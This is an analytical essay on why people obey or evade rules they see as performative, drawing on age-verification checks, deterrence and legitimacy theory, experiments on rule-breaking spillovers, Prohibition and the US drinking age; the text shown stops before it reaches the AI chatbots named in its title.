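# Do people comply with safety restrictions they see as performative? Evidence from drug laws, age checks, content rules and AI chatbots

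## What makes a restriction look performative, and how people can respond

Many pornography sites ask new visitors whether they are over 18 and admit anyone who clicks "yes". In March 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos were failing to protect minors, partly because the sites relied on "a simple click", as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, similarly lists self-declaration of age in *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* as a method that is not capable of being highly effective.

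The tick box is a familiar example of a performative restriction, meaning a rule that the people subject to it believe exists for show. The definition depends on what they believe, whatever the rule's author intended. They might obey the rule anyway, ignore it, find a way round it or take their business elsewhere, and which they do is an open question. The same question comes up with drug laws, age limits on social media, rules at work, and the usage policies that set out what people may do with AI companies' models.

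### Unenforced, hypocritical, pointless

A rule can look performative if no one checks whether people keep it (unenforced), if the people who made it or people they favour are exempt (hypocritical), or if it does not serve its stated aim (pointless). The tick box is plainly unenforced, and many visitors would also call it pointless, since a child can simply tick it. It is not hypocritical, because everyone gets the same box. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Strasbourg body that follows media law, the Commission argued that the four platforms cared more about commercial concerns than about the risks to minors, but a rule-maker's self-interest is a different fault from exempting some people from the rule.

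A rule can be unenforced, hypocritical or pointless without being either of the other two. A ban on using a phone at the wheel is unenforced on a remote road with no police, but drivers there may still accept that doing so is dangerous. A company's ban on sharing passwords has a good purpose and is enforced when junior staff are sacked for breaking it, but it is hypocritical if the directors share theirs freely. A two-hour parking limit is pointless on a street that is always half empty, even if the warden fines everyone who overstays, including the mayor.

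One feature tends to suggest another. People who notice that a rule is not enforced may conclude that the rule-maker does not think it matters, so the rule starts to look pointless too. Patchy enforcement can look like hypocrisy to the few people who are fined.

Supporters of some laws never expected much enforcement. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, describe campaigners who fight over a law to make a statement about their society, even where they see almost no chance of changing anyone's behaviour. Their examples include American sodomy laws and an Israeli law that forbids sexual harassment by any citizen of any other citizen, anywhere. No police force could apply the Israeli law to every encounter, but Bilz and Nadler think both sides understood that the moral status of women was at stake. A law like that is largely unenforced, but it is pointless only if its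 aim was to stop each act of harassment rather than to declare something. Two citizens who read its purpose differently will disagree about whether it is performative, even if both have the facts right.

### What people do about such rules

A 15-year-old who lands on a site meant for adults may comply and close the page. If the site only states in its terms of use that it is for adults, the teenager can carry on without deceiving anyone, which is passive non-compliance. Circumvention is a deliberate act to get past a restriction, such as falsely clicking "over 18" or holding an older brother's passport up to the camera. Substitution is moving to a site that has no check. People can also openly protest or appeal. The teenager could sign a petition against age checks, and an adult whom a face scan has mistaken for a child could ask the site to check again.

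Substitution is easy to overlook because a site can count the visitors it loses but not see where they go. In Britain, traffic fell sharply at many pornography sites that brought in age checks and grew at some sites without them, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, and almost half of the pornography services that children visit have no age checks. A regulator therefore cannot work out how many children have stopped looking at pornography just from a fall in visits to the sites that obey the law.

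Studies that report a single figure for "non-compliance" combine these responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 under-age visitors use a site when it introduces a face scan for new accounts. Thirty stop viewing the restricted material altogether, 40 move to a site with no checks, 20 get past the scan with an older friend's help, and 10 keep using old accounts, which the site doesn't check. Three accurate figures could then give different impressions of how many complied. The site's traffic records would show that 70 of the 100 had left, which looks like 70% compliance. A survey asking the same teenagers whether they still see the restricted material would find that 70 do, which looks like 70% failure. Another survey, asking who has "got round" an age check, would find 20.

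The remedy differs for each group. A better scan would affect the 20 who fooled it, while the ten on old accounts only need to be asked for proof of age. Neither measure would affect the 40 who left, and a stricter scan would probably make more people leave. Counts of compliance have a similar flaw, because they usually include people who never wanted to do what the rule forbids.

### Why people obey, and why they stop

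The oldest answer is fear of punishment. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave deterrence its standard mathematical form. In the model of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than the utility the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. If Y is the income from the offence (counting psychological rewards as well as money), f the money equivalent of the punishment, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility function, the expected utility is

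p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

A rise in either p or f lowers this sum, so offences should fall. On this account, the punishment for breaking an unenforced rule should deter no one, however severe it is on paper, because p is zero. Hypocrisy and pointlessness should not matter unless they change someone's own chance of being punished. For example, a director's immunity does not reduce a junior employee's chance of being sacked.

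In Becker's model, even an honest rule-maker might leave most breaches alone, because police and courts cost money and society has to decide how many offences to tolerate. If offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would be to cut the probability of punishment almost to zero and make the punishment enormous. Becker took the evidence of the time to show that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. In the model, that means they like risk, and the case for near-zero enforcement then fails. Still, most people would experience rare, heavy penalties as no enforcement at all, so a rule can look performative because its maker is trying to limit enforcement costs.

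The psychologist Tom Tyler put much less weight on punishment. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) drew on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago, 804 of whom were interviewed again a year later. People were more likely to comply when they saw the legal authorities as legitimate, meaning that they believed the authorities had a right to be obeyed, apart from any penalty. Legitimacy depended on procedural justice, which is how fair people find the way an authority makes and applies its rules. Tyler's later summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, ranks people's own sense of right and wrong first among the influences the study compared, legitimacy second, and the perceived risk of punishment last.

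The ranking should be treated with some caution because it rests on what people told an interviewer about their own law-breaking. Those who think well of the courts may also want to see themselves as law-abiding, and so underreport their offences. Perceived risk could also look weak because the real risk of a penalty is low for most everyday offences, so perceptions of it vary too little to explain much. We therefore can't infer much from the survey about how people would behave if the chance of a penalty rose to nine in ten.

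Tyler's account gives a reason why hypocrisy matters. Tyler lists four things that people want from a fair procedure: a chance to give their side, neutral decisions that apply rules consistently, respectful treatment, and authorities who are honest and take their needs into account. Exempting favoured people from a rule is inconsistent, and giving a false rationale for it is dishonest. Leniency can also seem unfair. Chicago traffic judges once commonly dismissed the cases of people who turned up in person, on the theory that the trip to court was punishment enough. Tyler interviewed these people and found them angry because they had wanted a hearing, even though they had paid no fine and had no record. This suggests that officials who quietly let a rule lapse should not count on gratitude.

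The effect of pointlessness on compliance is less clear on this view. A pointless rule loses the support of personal morality, because there seems to be nothing wrong with the act it forbids, but legitimacy can still support it. Tyler reports that almost all Americans agree they should obey the law even when they think it is wrong, though agreeing with this in an interview doesn't commit them to anything.

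Deterrence and legitimacy concern people's reasons for holding back, while Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance concerns the attraction of what is forbidden. According to the theory, when a rule threatens a freedom, people feel an urge to restore it, and one way is to do what the rule forbids. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) restates the theory and cites examples such as video games that became more attractive to young people because of their age ratings. Schumpe and Leander also concede that the theory is incomplete. Two reviews covering more than fifty years of research called reactance a puzzling phenomenon, and researchers who try to measure the urge mostly end up measuring anger and counter-arguments.

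Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, propose that people come to accept a restriction that is certain and complete, and resent one that is not. Their examples of an incomplete restriction include a ban that exempts some people and a ban that is difficult to enforce, which resemble hypocritical and unenforced rules. However, their experiments varied only the chance that a proposed law would take effect, so extending the idea to exemptions and weak enforcement is an inference. Schumpe and Leander, by contrast, describe a later version of Brehm's theory in which reactance is weakest when the forbidden act is either impossible or very easy. If that is right, a tick box should provoke hardly anyone, because a rule people can get past with one click barely threatens their freedom. The most annoying rules would be those that get in the way but can still be evaded.

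Explaining the reason for a restriction may not make it less annoying. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015) found that students reported as much reactance to a restriction with a justification as to one without, but the study had only 57 students, who imagined a landlord's refusal. Wording seems to make some difference. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies from 2005 to 2024, reports a modest correlation of 0.20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance.

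The last of the main theories is the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* sets out her view that people follow a social norm when they believe both that enough others in their community conform, and that enough others think they ought to conform too and might penalise them if they don't. The first belief may be enough when obeying requires no sacrifice, as with driving on the agreed side of the road, but people usually need both when it does.

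Under these conditions, an unenforced rule can last a long time if people keep believing that their neighbours obey it. Bilz and Nadler describe how this belief can build up. People see what others do but not why, so they assume that a neighbour who obeys a new law is simply behaving well, and they copy the neighbour. The same process should be able to run in reverse once people can see others breaking the rule. A rule-maker who breaks it in public then does extra damage, by giving people evidence both that others do not conform and that those who demand conformity do not mean it. A teenager alone with a tick box cannot see what others click and has to guess.

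These accounts can overlap, and most people probably obey for several reasons at once. In an online experiment reported in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), 55 to 70% of participants followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, even though they were alone and anonymous and faced no penalty for breaking it. Fear of punishment cannot explain their compliance. The other 30 to 45% broke the rule, so they would need another reason to comply.

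### A simple decision rule

One inequality can hold most of these ideas. A person breaks a rule when

B > E + pS + M.

B is the benefit of breaking the rule, and E is the effort it takes. The chance of a penalty is p and its size is S, so pS is the expected penalty. M is the person's moral reluctance to disobey, which includes both the sense that the act is wrong and the sense that the rule-maker has a right to obedience. Becker's theory is mainly about pS, although it also allows for differences in people's willingness to commit an illegal act, which could reflect something like M. Tyler's theory is about M. Reactance raises B. Social norms mostly affect M, but they also affect S when neighbours or colleagues impose the penalty.

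Let B be 10, E be 2, p be 0.05, S be 40 and M be 8. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the total cost of breaking the rule is 2 + 2 + 8 = 12. That is more than 10, so the person complies. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary, since moral cost has no standard measure. Each later row of the table starts from these numbers and changes one or two of them.

| Case | B | E | pS | M | Total cost | Result |
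|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | Complies |
| Person loses respect for the rule | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Breaks it |
| Effort and checks disappear | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Breaks it |
| Ban makes the act more tempting | 13 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 | Breaks it |

Halving M brings the total down to 8, and so does setting E and p to zero. The two cases would look identical to an observer who can see only whether people keep the rule. But the person in the second row has stopped believing in the rule, perhaps after watching a manager ignore it, while the person in the third row believes in it as much as before. A small obstacle is enough to make the person in the third row comply again, because putting E back to 2 raises the total to 10, and the benefit no longer exceeds it. A campaign to explain the rule would be mostly wasted on this person, who already accepts it.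 The person in the second row already faces that small obstacle and breaks the rule anyway. To change that, the rule-maker would have to double the chance of a penalty, to 0.10, or win back the lost respect by dropping the exemption or giving an honest reason. In the last row, making the rule more polite might do more good than making it stricter.

The inequality leaves out substitution, but it is easy to add. Suppose another site offers a benefit of 6 for an effort of 1, and the person feels no guilt about using it because it has no such rule. With the starting values, breaking the rule is worth 10 − 12, or −2, going without is worth 0, and going elsewhere is worth 6 − 1, or 5. The person therefore leaves. The first site would count this as a success, and stricter enforcement there would not change the person's choice. Becker also allowed for substitution in a footnote, where the number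 of offences of one kind depends partly on the penalties for competing offences.

A harder problem is that changing one term can change the others. Dropping all checks sets p to zero, and it may also lower M, because people infer that the rule never mattered. Heavier policing raises p, but Tyler warns that it can also undermine legitimacy, which would lower M and offset part of the gain. If people resent the policing, B rises too. So even a before-and-after comparison that finds fewer violations under heavier enforcement does not show how much of the drop came from fear.

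This confusion of causes is the main difficulty in interpreting the evidence on performative restrictions. Most of that evidence is counts of how many people drank under age, gave a false birth date or used a forbidden tool at work. If 60% of people ignore a rule, they may despise it, but they could equally respect it and have met no obstacle to breaking it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to vary one cause and hold the others fixed, or at least ask people what they thought of the rule before they broke it.

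## Experiments on unjust laws, hypocritical leaders and arbitrary rules

Lawyers and politicians have long claimed that when people lose respect for one bad law, they lose some respect for all laws. *Flouting the Law*, a 2005 paper by Nadler, named this claim the Flouting Thesis. Nadler, a legal scholar at Northwestern University, found no experimental tests of the claim, so ran three experiments, randomly choosing which participants learned of something unjust. Random assignment avoids a problem with surveys, in which people who already cheat on their taxes may call the tax system unfair to excuse themselves.

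### Does disrespect for one law spread to others?

In Nadler's first experiment, 98 undergraduates read six newspaper stories, supposedly to judge the quality of the journalism. Three were about laws: the government's power to seize property, a change to income tax, and a proposal to let landlords search tenants' homes without a warrant. Some students read versions that stressed the benefits of these laws, and others read versions that made the laws look unjust. A different experimenter then asked the students, in what looked like a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as speeding, copying software illegally and taking office supplies home.

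Students who had read about unjust laws said they were more likely to break the law than students who had read favourable stories. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations, so a typical student in the first group scored higher than about two-thirds of the second. But copying software was the only one of the eight offences to show a statistically significant difference on its own. Tax evasion showed no difference, even though one of the stories was about tax. Nadler points out that most 18-year-olds have little experience of filing a tax return. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the favourable stories may have made students more law-abiding while the hostile ones had no effect.

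In the other two experiments, participants made a decision instead of a forecast. They learned about David Cash, a real 18-year-old who saw a friend restrain a seven-year-old girl in a casino bathroom, walked out, and did nothing while the friend raped and murdered her. They then read an invented ending in which Cash either went to prison for a year or escaped punishment. Next they acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping cart. The man had two earlier convictions, so a guilty verdict would send him to prison for life. The judge's instructions required a conviction, so Nadler counted "not guilty" as a refusal to follow the law.

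Among students, Cash's fate made no overall difference to verdicts. The acquittal rate was 43% when Cash escaped punishment and 41% when Cash went to prison. Women acquitted more often after the unjust ending (46% against 32%) and men less often (38% against 57%), which Nadler had not expected. When Nadler repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, this split disappeared and the predicted effect emerged, with 39% acquitting after the unjust ending and 16% after the just one. Among participants who had read nothing about Cash, 24% acquitted, which did not differ reliably from either group. Nadler's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Perceived Injustice on Deference to the Law* (2000), also reports that group identity altered the effect on verdicts.

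Acquitting the homeless man is an odd measure of lawlessness, though. Someone who has just read that Cash went free may find it grotesque to imprison a man for life over a shopping cart. That juror is comparing two punishments, and might still be just as willing to obey other laws, such as speed limits.

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, measured petty dishonesty. Students read about a doctor on trial for an unlawful late-term abortion, whom the jury either convicted or acquitted. At the end of the session, the researchers asked everyone to put their pens in a box, having numbered the pens in invisible ink to tell who kept one. After a conviction, 25% of the students with strong pro-choice views kept the pen, against 4% of the rest. After an acquittal, none of the strongly pro-choice students kept it, against 15% of the rest.

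These percentages reflect only 11 missing pens. Combined with the published test statistics, they imply that after a conviction three of 12 students took a pen, compared with one of 28, and after an acquittal none of 28 did, compared with seven of 47. Overall, about the same share of students took pens after a conviction (10%) as after an acquittal (9%). This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts that only people with a moral stake in the case will react, but the evidence that an offensive verdict makes such people dishonest rests on just three students who took pens.

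Mullen and Nadler also varied the fairness of the trial. In the unfair version, the prosecutor defied a gag order, opponents of abortion packed the jury, and the judge blocked the doctor's closing statement. Students recognised the unfairness, but it had no reliable effect on whether they took the pen. This is some evidence against Tyler's view that fair procedures sustain obedience, but there were so few thefts that the study could easily have missed an effect.

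In a second study, 106 adults wrote about another person's immoral act, a frustrating experience or a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn up to $2 extra. Of those who had recalled an immoral act, 76% reported tails, compared with 63% after the frustrating experience and 61% after the typical Tuesday. Only the 76% differed reliably from the 50% expected from honest reports. This does not show that the groups differed from one another, and a 15-point gap between groups of about 25 and 43 people could easily be luck.

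Studies of stated intentions and studies of actual behaviour therefore found effects in the same direction, but the evidence on behaviour is weak. None of these studies checked whether people did what they said they would do, so the students who predicted they would copy more software might never have copied any.

### How far rule-breaking spreads

A later field experiment provides much better evidence on theft. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, hired 99 people for what seemed to be an ordinary job cataloguing library books. For the first 25 minutes, some of them collected data from texts that mentioned tax evasion by celebrities. The cleanest comparison used biographies of the same celebrities with or without the passages on tax. Six of the 24 workers who read the full biographies stole a pen from the desk, compared with none of the 25 who read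 the versions without those passages. In a similar comparison using newspaper articles, theft rose from 4% to 32%.

The workers who had read about tax evasion catalogued just as many books as the others, even though they earned a fixed wage and had no supervisor in the room. Goerg and colleagues had asked a separate group to compare the relevant norms, and that group judged that stealing from an employer was more like tax evasion than slacking off was. This suggests that bad examples weaken respect for similar rules first.

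The same team tested that idea in a Berlin laboratory. Each participant saw how an earlier participant had reported a die roll, either honestly or with a lie that earned more money. The observer then did a task with its own rule and a reward for breaking it. The table gives the share of decisions that broke the rule.

| Observer's own task | After an honest example | After a dishonest example |
|---|---|---|
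| Report the number on a die | 64% | 84% |
| Report which side of a screen has more dots | 52% | 72% |
| Wait at red lights on a screen | 55% | 61% |
| Wait at red lights, after a chance to lie about a die | 61% | 79% |
| Wait at red lights, after a forced honest report of a die | 71% | 71% |

Seeing someone lie about a die roll made people about 20 percentage points more likely to lie about a die roll themselves, and increased lying about dots by about as much. It had a small, statistically insignificant effect on whether they broke the red-light rule, which other students had rated as the least similar to the die rule. That effect grew to 18 points when observers first had a chance to lie about a die roll themselves, and vanished when the computer made them report the roll honestly. Goerg and colleagues describe this as a slippery slope, in which people copy the offence they have seen and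 then find a different offence easier.

They also estimated how much weight people gave to doing the right thing. In their model, the utility of an action x is

U(x) = βπ(x) + φN(x),

where π(x) is the money it earns, N(x) is how appropriate other people consider it on a scale from 1 to 4, and β and φ are the weights on each. The ratio φ/β is then the price a person puts on behaving appropriately. After a dishonest example, this ratio fell by 46% in the die task, 13% in the dots task and 3% in the red-light task. In terms of the decision rule set out earlier, watching someone else cheat lowered the moral cost of cheating, and did so most for the same offence.

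The evidence that rule-breaking spreads to similar rules is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't spread further. Each row of the table is based on fewer than 100 people, which makes it hard to tell an effect of 6 points from one of 18. The share of participants crossing red lights after an honest example ranged from 55% to 71% across three versions of the experiment, a spread nearly as large as the effects under study. The experiments also don't test Nadler's claim directly, because participants saw a person break a reasonable rule rather than seeing an unjust rule.

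### Leaders who break the rules

The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1928 dissent on wiretapping, which Nadler quotes, "If the Government becomes a lawbreaker, it breeds contempt for law." In *The power of example*, Ajzenman (2018) tested this idea in Mexico by combining audits of how municipalities spend federal money with records of cheating in a compulsory national exam. A federal agency conducts the audits and publishes the results about two years after the spending. Software identified cheats by finding pupils in the same classroom whose wrong answers were too similar.

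Ajzenman compared changes in cheating in places where an audit had just exposed corruption with changes elsewhere. After an exposure, secondary school pupils became 10% more likely to cheat, while primary school pupils showed no effect. The increase came when the news broke, not when officials misused the money two years earlier, and it was larger where people had thought the ruling party honest. Schools did not punish cheating in this exam, so fear of punishment cannot explain the change. The most likely cause is a shift in what pupils thought acceptable. Adults also seem to have changed their views. Those interviewed just after an exposure expressed about 30% more "uncivic" values than similar adults interviewed just before.

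The effect on cheating is small in absolute terms. Average cheating rates were about 2 to 7%, depending on the year and grade, according to Ajzenman's 2020 appendix to *The Power of Example*. A 10% increase would raise a 5% rate to 5.5%, or one more cheat for every 200 pupils. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the increase was statistically significant only for the most serious quarter of corruption. The mayors were also not hypocrites about exams. They had broken rules on public money, and the pupils responded by breaking exam rules that the mayors had not made.

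A British scandal comes closer to hypocrisy in the strict sense. In May 2020 newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had taken his family 270 miles from London to Durham during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright of University College London examined the consequences in a letter to *The Lancet*, using more than 220,000 survey responses from 24 April to 11 June, according to Civil Service World's *Public confidence in government's handling of coronavirus shattered by Dominic Cummings effect*. Confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic dropped in England, but there was no similar fall in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments and lockdown rules. Bad news about the virus itself would presumably have lowered confidence in all three.

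Weekly political surveys support the timing. Confidence fell after earlier government announcements, then held steady for two weeks until the Cummings story brought a second, sudden drop. But an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020), a British press office for scientists, said that trust was already lower in England and that the affair may have been a "last straw".

The effect on behaviour is harder to establish. Adherence in England was already falling before the story broke, and the decline grew afterwards relative to the other two nations. However, England was also easing its lockdown on a different timetable, which could have led people to be less careful. Adherence was also self-reported, and people who were furious with Cummings may have become more willing to admit breaking the rules. The letter provides fairly good evidence that the affair reduced trust in the government,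 but only suggestive evidence that it caused people to break the rules.

People who lose trust in their leaders may still follow the rules. *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* reports an international survey in which people who trusted their government more were more willing to take precautions and gave them up more slowly, but the researchers caution against inferring cause from this. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* reports that early pandemic studies linked compliance to trust, but in some cases to mistrust. For example, someone who thinks the government is incompetent may take extra care to stay at home. Badman, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, linked compliance to trust in institutions rather than trust in leaders. If they are right, a scandal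 could ruin the reputation of an adviser or even a prime minister without much effect on how many people follow health advice.

### Pointless rules with nobody watching

How much an unjust law or a dishonest leader can reduce obedience depends on how much people obeyed beforehand. Experiments by Gächter and colleagues give an idea of this starting level, as most participants followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money. Participants had to move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light. They began with 20 units of money, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit every second. The light took 12 seconds to turn green. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for the green light, but also made it clear that participants could move on at any time and would earn most by hurrying.

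Seventy per cent waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions about how their choices affected their pay, 58% waited, so some people probably obeyed because they hadn't thought about the cost. Habit at traffic lights seems to matter little, because 60% still obeyed when a cross above a grey waiting area replaced the light. Students in a Nottingham laboratory obeyed at the same rate.

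These figures vary across experiments. In the Berlin experiments by Goerg and colleagues, which used a similar task with five red lights, people waited at fewer than half of the lights even after seeing an honest example. Full obedience cost €3 there, compared with about 50 cents in the experiments by Gächter and colleagues. Gächter and colleagues also collected most of their data from American workers on one online platform between 2014 and 2018, and they did not register their plans in advance.

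A more basic doubt is whether the participants thought the rule was pointless. They may have assumed that the researcher who told them to wait had a reason. Gächter and colleagues reply that they wanted to study obedience to a stated demand. That is fair given their aim, but giving an unexplained rule the benefit of the doubt is different from concluding that it is for show.

The participants also cared about other people's opinions, even though they were alone. In a separate group of onlookers, 90% expected most people to disapprove of someone who went before the light turned green. About 23% of participants would wait regardless of what others did or thought. Roughly another 30% would wait only if enough other people obeyed the rule or disapproved of breaking it.

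That second group makes obedience fragile. When participants could watch recordings of earlier players, seeing one rule-breaker in a group lowered obedience by around eight percentage points from a baseline of 77%. Seeing obedient players did not reliably raise it. When participants saw six rule-breakers and nobody obeying, 55% still waited. Some of the effect persisted when participants played alone again, with those who had seen only rule-breakers about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule than those who had seen none.

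The legal scholar Christoph Engel found the same contagion in *Crime as conditional rule violation*. Participants were more likely to break an arbitrary rule, and broke it more seriously, when more of their peers broke it. The pattern appeared again when Engel described everyday offences to people in short written scenarios. It was strongest for speeding, perhaps because drivers can see how fast everyone else is going. Teenagers deciding whether to keep a social media account despite a ban can see what their friends do just as easily.

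Engel stresses how readily violations spread, while Gächter and colleagues stress how many people keep following the rules, but their results are compatible. *Group identity and peer effects in rule following*, a study of 7,033 online workers who chose between two paths in a maze, found both that examples of rule-breaking led to more of it and that overall compliance stayed high. The researchers had expected the rule-breaker's group membership to matter, but the results went against their hypotheses.

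### What happens when a rule gains a penalty or a purpose

Gächter and colleagues also changed the rule, with about 500 people in each version. When waiting had no purpose and nobody punished rule-breakers, 55% obeyed. In the next version, jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and 61% obeyed. Adding a 10% chance of losing all one's earnings left obedience almost unchanged, at 62%. Raising that chance to 90% increased obedience to 78%.

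The weak penalty failed much as Becker's model would predict. Waiting cost people about half of their earnings for certain, while a 10% risk of losing everything cost them only a tenth on average, so breaking the rule still paid. When the risk was 90%, breaking the rule no longer paid, but 22% still broke it. Some may have been gambling, and about 6% of participants said they would break the rule whatever other people did.

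Lack of enforcement has therefore had the most direct causal test of the three features that can make a rule look performative. When the stakes were small, occasional enforcement had about the same effect as none, while near-certain enforcement raised compliance by 16 points. But participants knew the chance of a penalty from the start, so they could not conclude from watching others go unpunished that the rule had never mattered.

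These experiments only partly test whether pointlessness itself reduces compliance. The Red Cross donation gave an empty rule a purpose, and obedience rose by about seven points, with a margin of error from roughly one point to 13. But the donation also gave rule-breaking a victim, so the increase may reflect kindness to the charity more than respect for a sensible rule. Nadler's work on unjust laws doesn't settle the question, because an unjust law can serve its aim very well. A power to seize property without a conviction might be effective against drug dealers, and some people would object to it more because it was effective.

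Hypocrisy is the least tested of the three. Ajzenman's mayors had authority but broke a different rule from the one the pupils faced. The celebrities and fellow participants in the other experiments had no authority. Cummings worked for the government that made the lockdown rules, but researchers could not randomly assign people to a comparison group in which he had stayed in London. A cheap experiment could show some participants the person who set the waiting rule jumping the light, and show others an ordinary player doing it. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a hypocritical leader does far more damage than any other visible rule-breaker or no more.

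## Drug and alcohol laws that many people disobey

The number of people who break a drug or alcohol law cannot show whether the law has failed, because it leaves out how many would have done the same thing without the law. Critics of these laws still often point to how many people break them. John McCardell, a former college president who campaigned to lower the American drinking age, called the limit of 21 an "abysmal failure" that had pushed drinking behind closed doors, according to Filter's *21 to Drink?*. Researchers can sometimes estimate how many people would drink or use cannabis without a legal restriction, because governments have banned both substances, legalised them again and set exact age limits. The stakes are higher than in the experiments on arbitrary rules, where obedience cost people a few dollars at most.

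### Drinking under Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the American constitution banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks. It did not ban drinking them, so the law depended mostly on cutting off the supply. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They looked at how closely figures such as cirrhosis deaths followed alcohol sales in years when sales were legal, then worked backwards from the deaths during Prohibition to estimate how much people drank.

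"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) found that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to between 60 and 70%. The later figure supports both the claim that most drinking survived Prohibition and the claim that Prohibition cut drinking by about a third. The rebound could mean that Americans lost respect for the law. But bootleggers also had time to organise, which would have made alcohol easier to get even if nobody's opinion of the law had changed.

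Alcohol consumption hardly changed immediately after repeal and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. If the ban had been reducing drinking by a third, one might expect a quick jump once it ended. But habits can outlast a law, and repeal came during the Depression, when many people had little to spend.

The indirect method has weaknesses. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after heavy drinkers stop, because the liver partly recovers, but an increase in drinking may take years or decades to raise them. The deaths could therefore understate a rebound in drinking. Arrests for drunkenness respond faster, but they also depend on how willing the police are to make them.

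It is also hard to tell how much of the fall was due to Prohibition. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used death rates from individual states and found that state bans had made very little difference. They estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20%. Cirrhosis was already declining before 1920, perhaps partly because of earlier federal measures against alcohol. Miron's earlier paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One explanation Miron considered was that the ban made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden. The data gave some support to another explanation, that illegal sellers escaped taxes and regulation and so did not have to charge much more.

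Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that Prohibition held down consumption per person long after repeal. It adds that American culture was deeply hostile to alcohol when the ban began, after a century of temperance campaigning and many successful state referendums. Prohibition was therefore not a law that most people saw as a sham from the start.

Some drinkers also switched from beer to spirits. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and the price of spirits by 270%, because whiskey is easier to smuggle than beer containing the same amount of alcohol. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that opposes such bans, but this explanation is plausible. Caulkins (2025), writing for the Manhattan Institute, argues that prohibitions often shrink a market but can make each unit sold more harmful. A fall in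 total drinking could therefore overstate the benefit to health.

Prohibition probably reduced drinking, especially in its first years, though the size of the reduction is disputed. The estimates cannot separate people who accepted the law from people who couldn't find or afford a drink.

### What happens on a 21st birthday

The American drinking age allows a much cleaner test. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. *Alcohol Use Before and After the 21st Birthday* (2009), a report by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, combined surveys of 39,065 people aged 20 or 21. Of those within a month of turning 21, 86% had already drunk alcohol, and 59% had done so in the past month.

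People who turned 21 last week are, on average, almost identical to people who will turn 21 next week, except that only the first group can legally buy a drink. A sharp difference between the two groups is therefore probably due to the law. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

Carpenter and Dobkin (2015), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime*, applied it to nearly all arrests in California from 1979 to 2006. They calculated the arrest rate at each exact age in days, for people aged 19 to 22, and fitted one curve to the ages below 21 and another to the ages above. In simplified form, the equation is

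y = α + β₁a + β₂a² + D(τ + γ₁a + γ₂a²) + error.

y is the arrest rate and a is age measured from the 21st birthday. D equals 0 before that birthday and 1 after it. The β terms let arrests rise or fall smoothly with age, and the γ terms let the curve have a different shape after 21. The estimated effect of legal access is τ, the gap between the two curves exactly at 21. Extra terms remove the effects of birthdays and the day after each, when celebrations can change arrest rates.

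There were 1,543 arrests a year for every 10,000 people just under 21. At 21, the total rate rose by 90, or 5.9%. Arrests for assault, robbery and drunk driving increased, while arrests for breaking the liquor laws fell by 80% because possessing alcohol was no longer an offence.

*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) found that people drank on 21% more days once they could do so legally, and that their death rate rose by 9%. The extra deaths came mainly from road accidents, alcohol overdoses and suicide. Carpenter and Dobkin later estimated that lowering the drinking age to 18 would cause about eight more deaths per 100,000 person-years among the young people affected, according to Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011).

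Some of the extra drinking at 21 is birthday celebration. In the SAMHSA surveys, the share who had drunk in the past month rose from 59% to 77% around the 21st birthday, then settled at about 70%. If 70% of 20-year-olds would drink in a typical month without the age limit, then out of every 100 of them, about 59 drink illegally, 11 abstain because of the law, and 30 would not have drunk anyway. On that assumption, the law fails to stop most of the people who want to drink, but it reduces the number of drinkers by about 15%.

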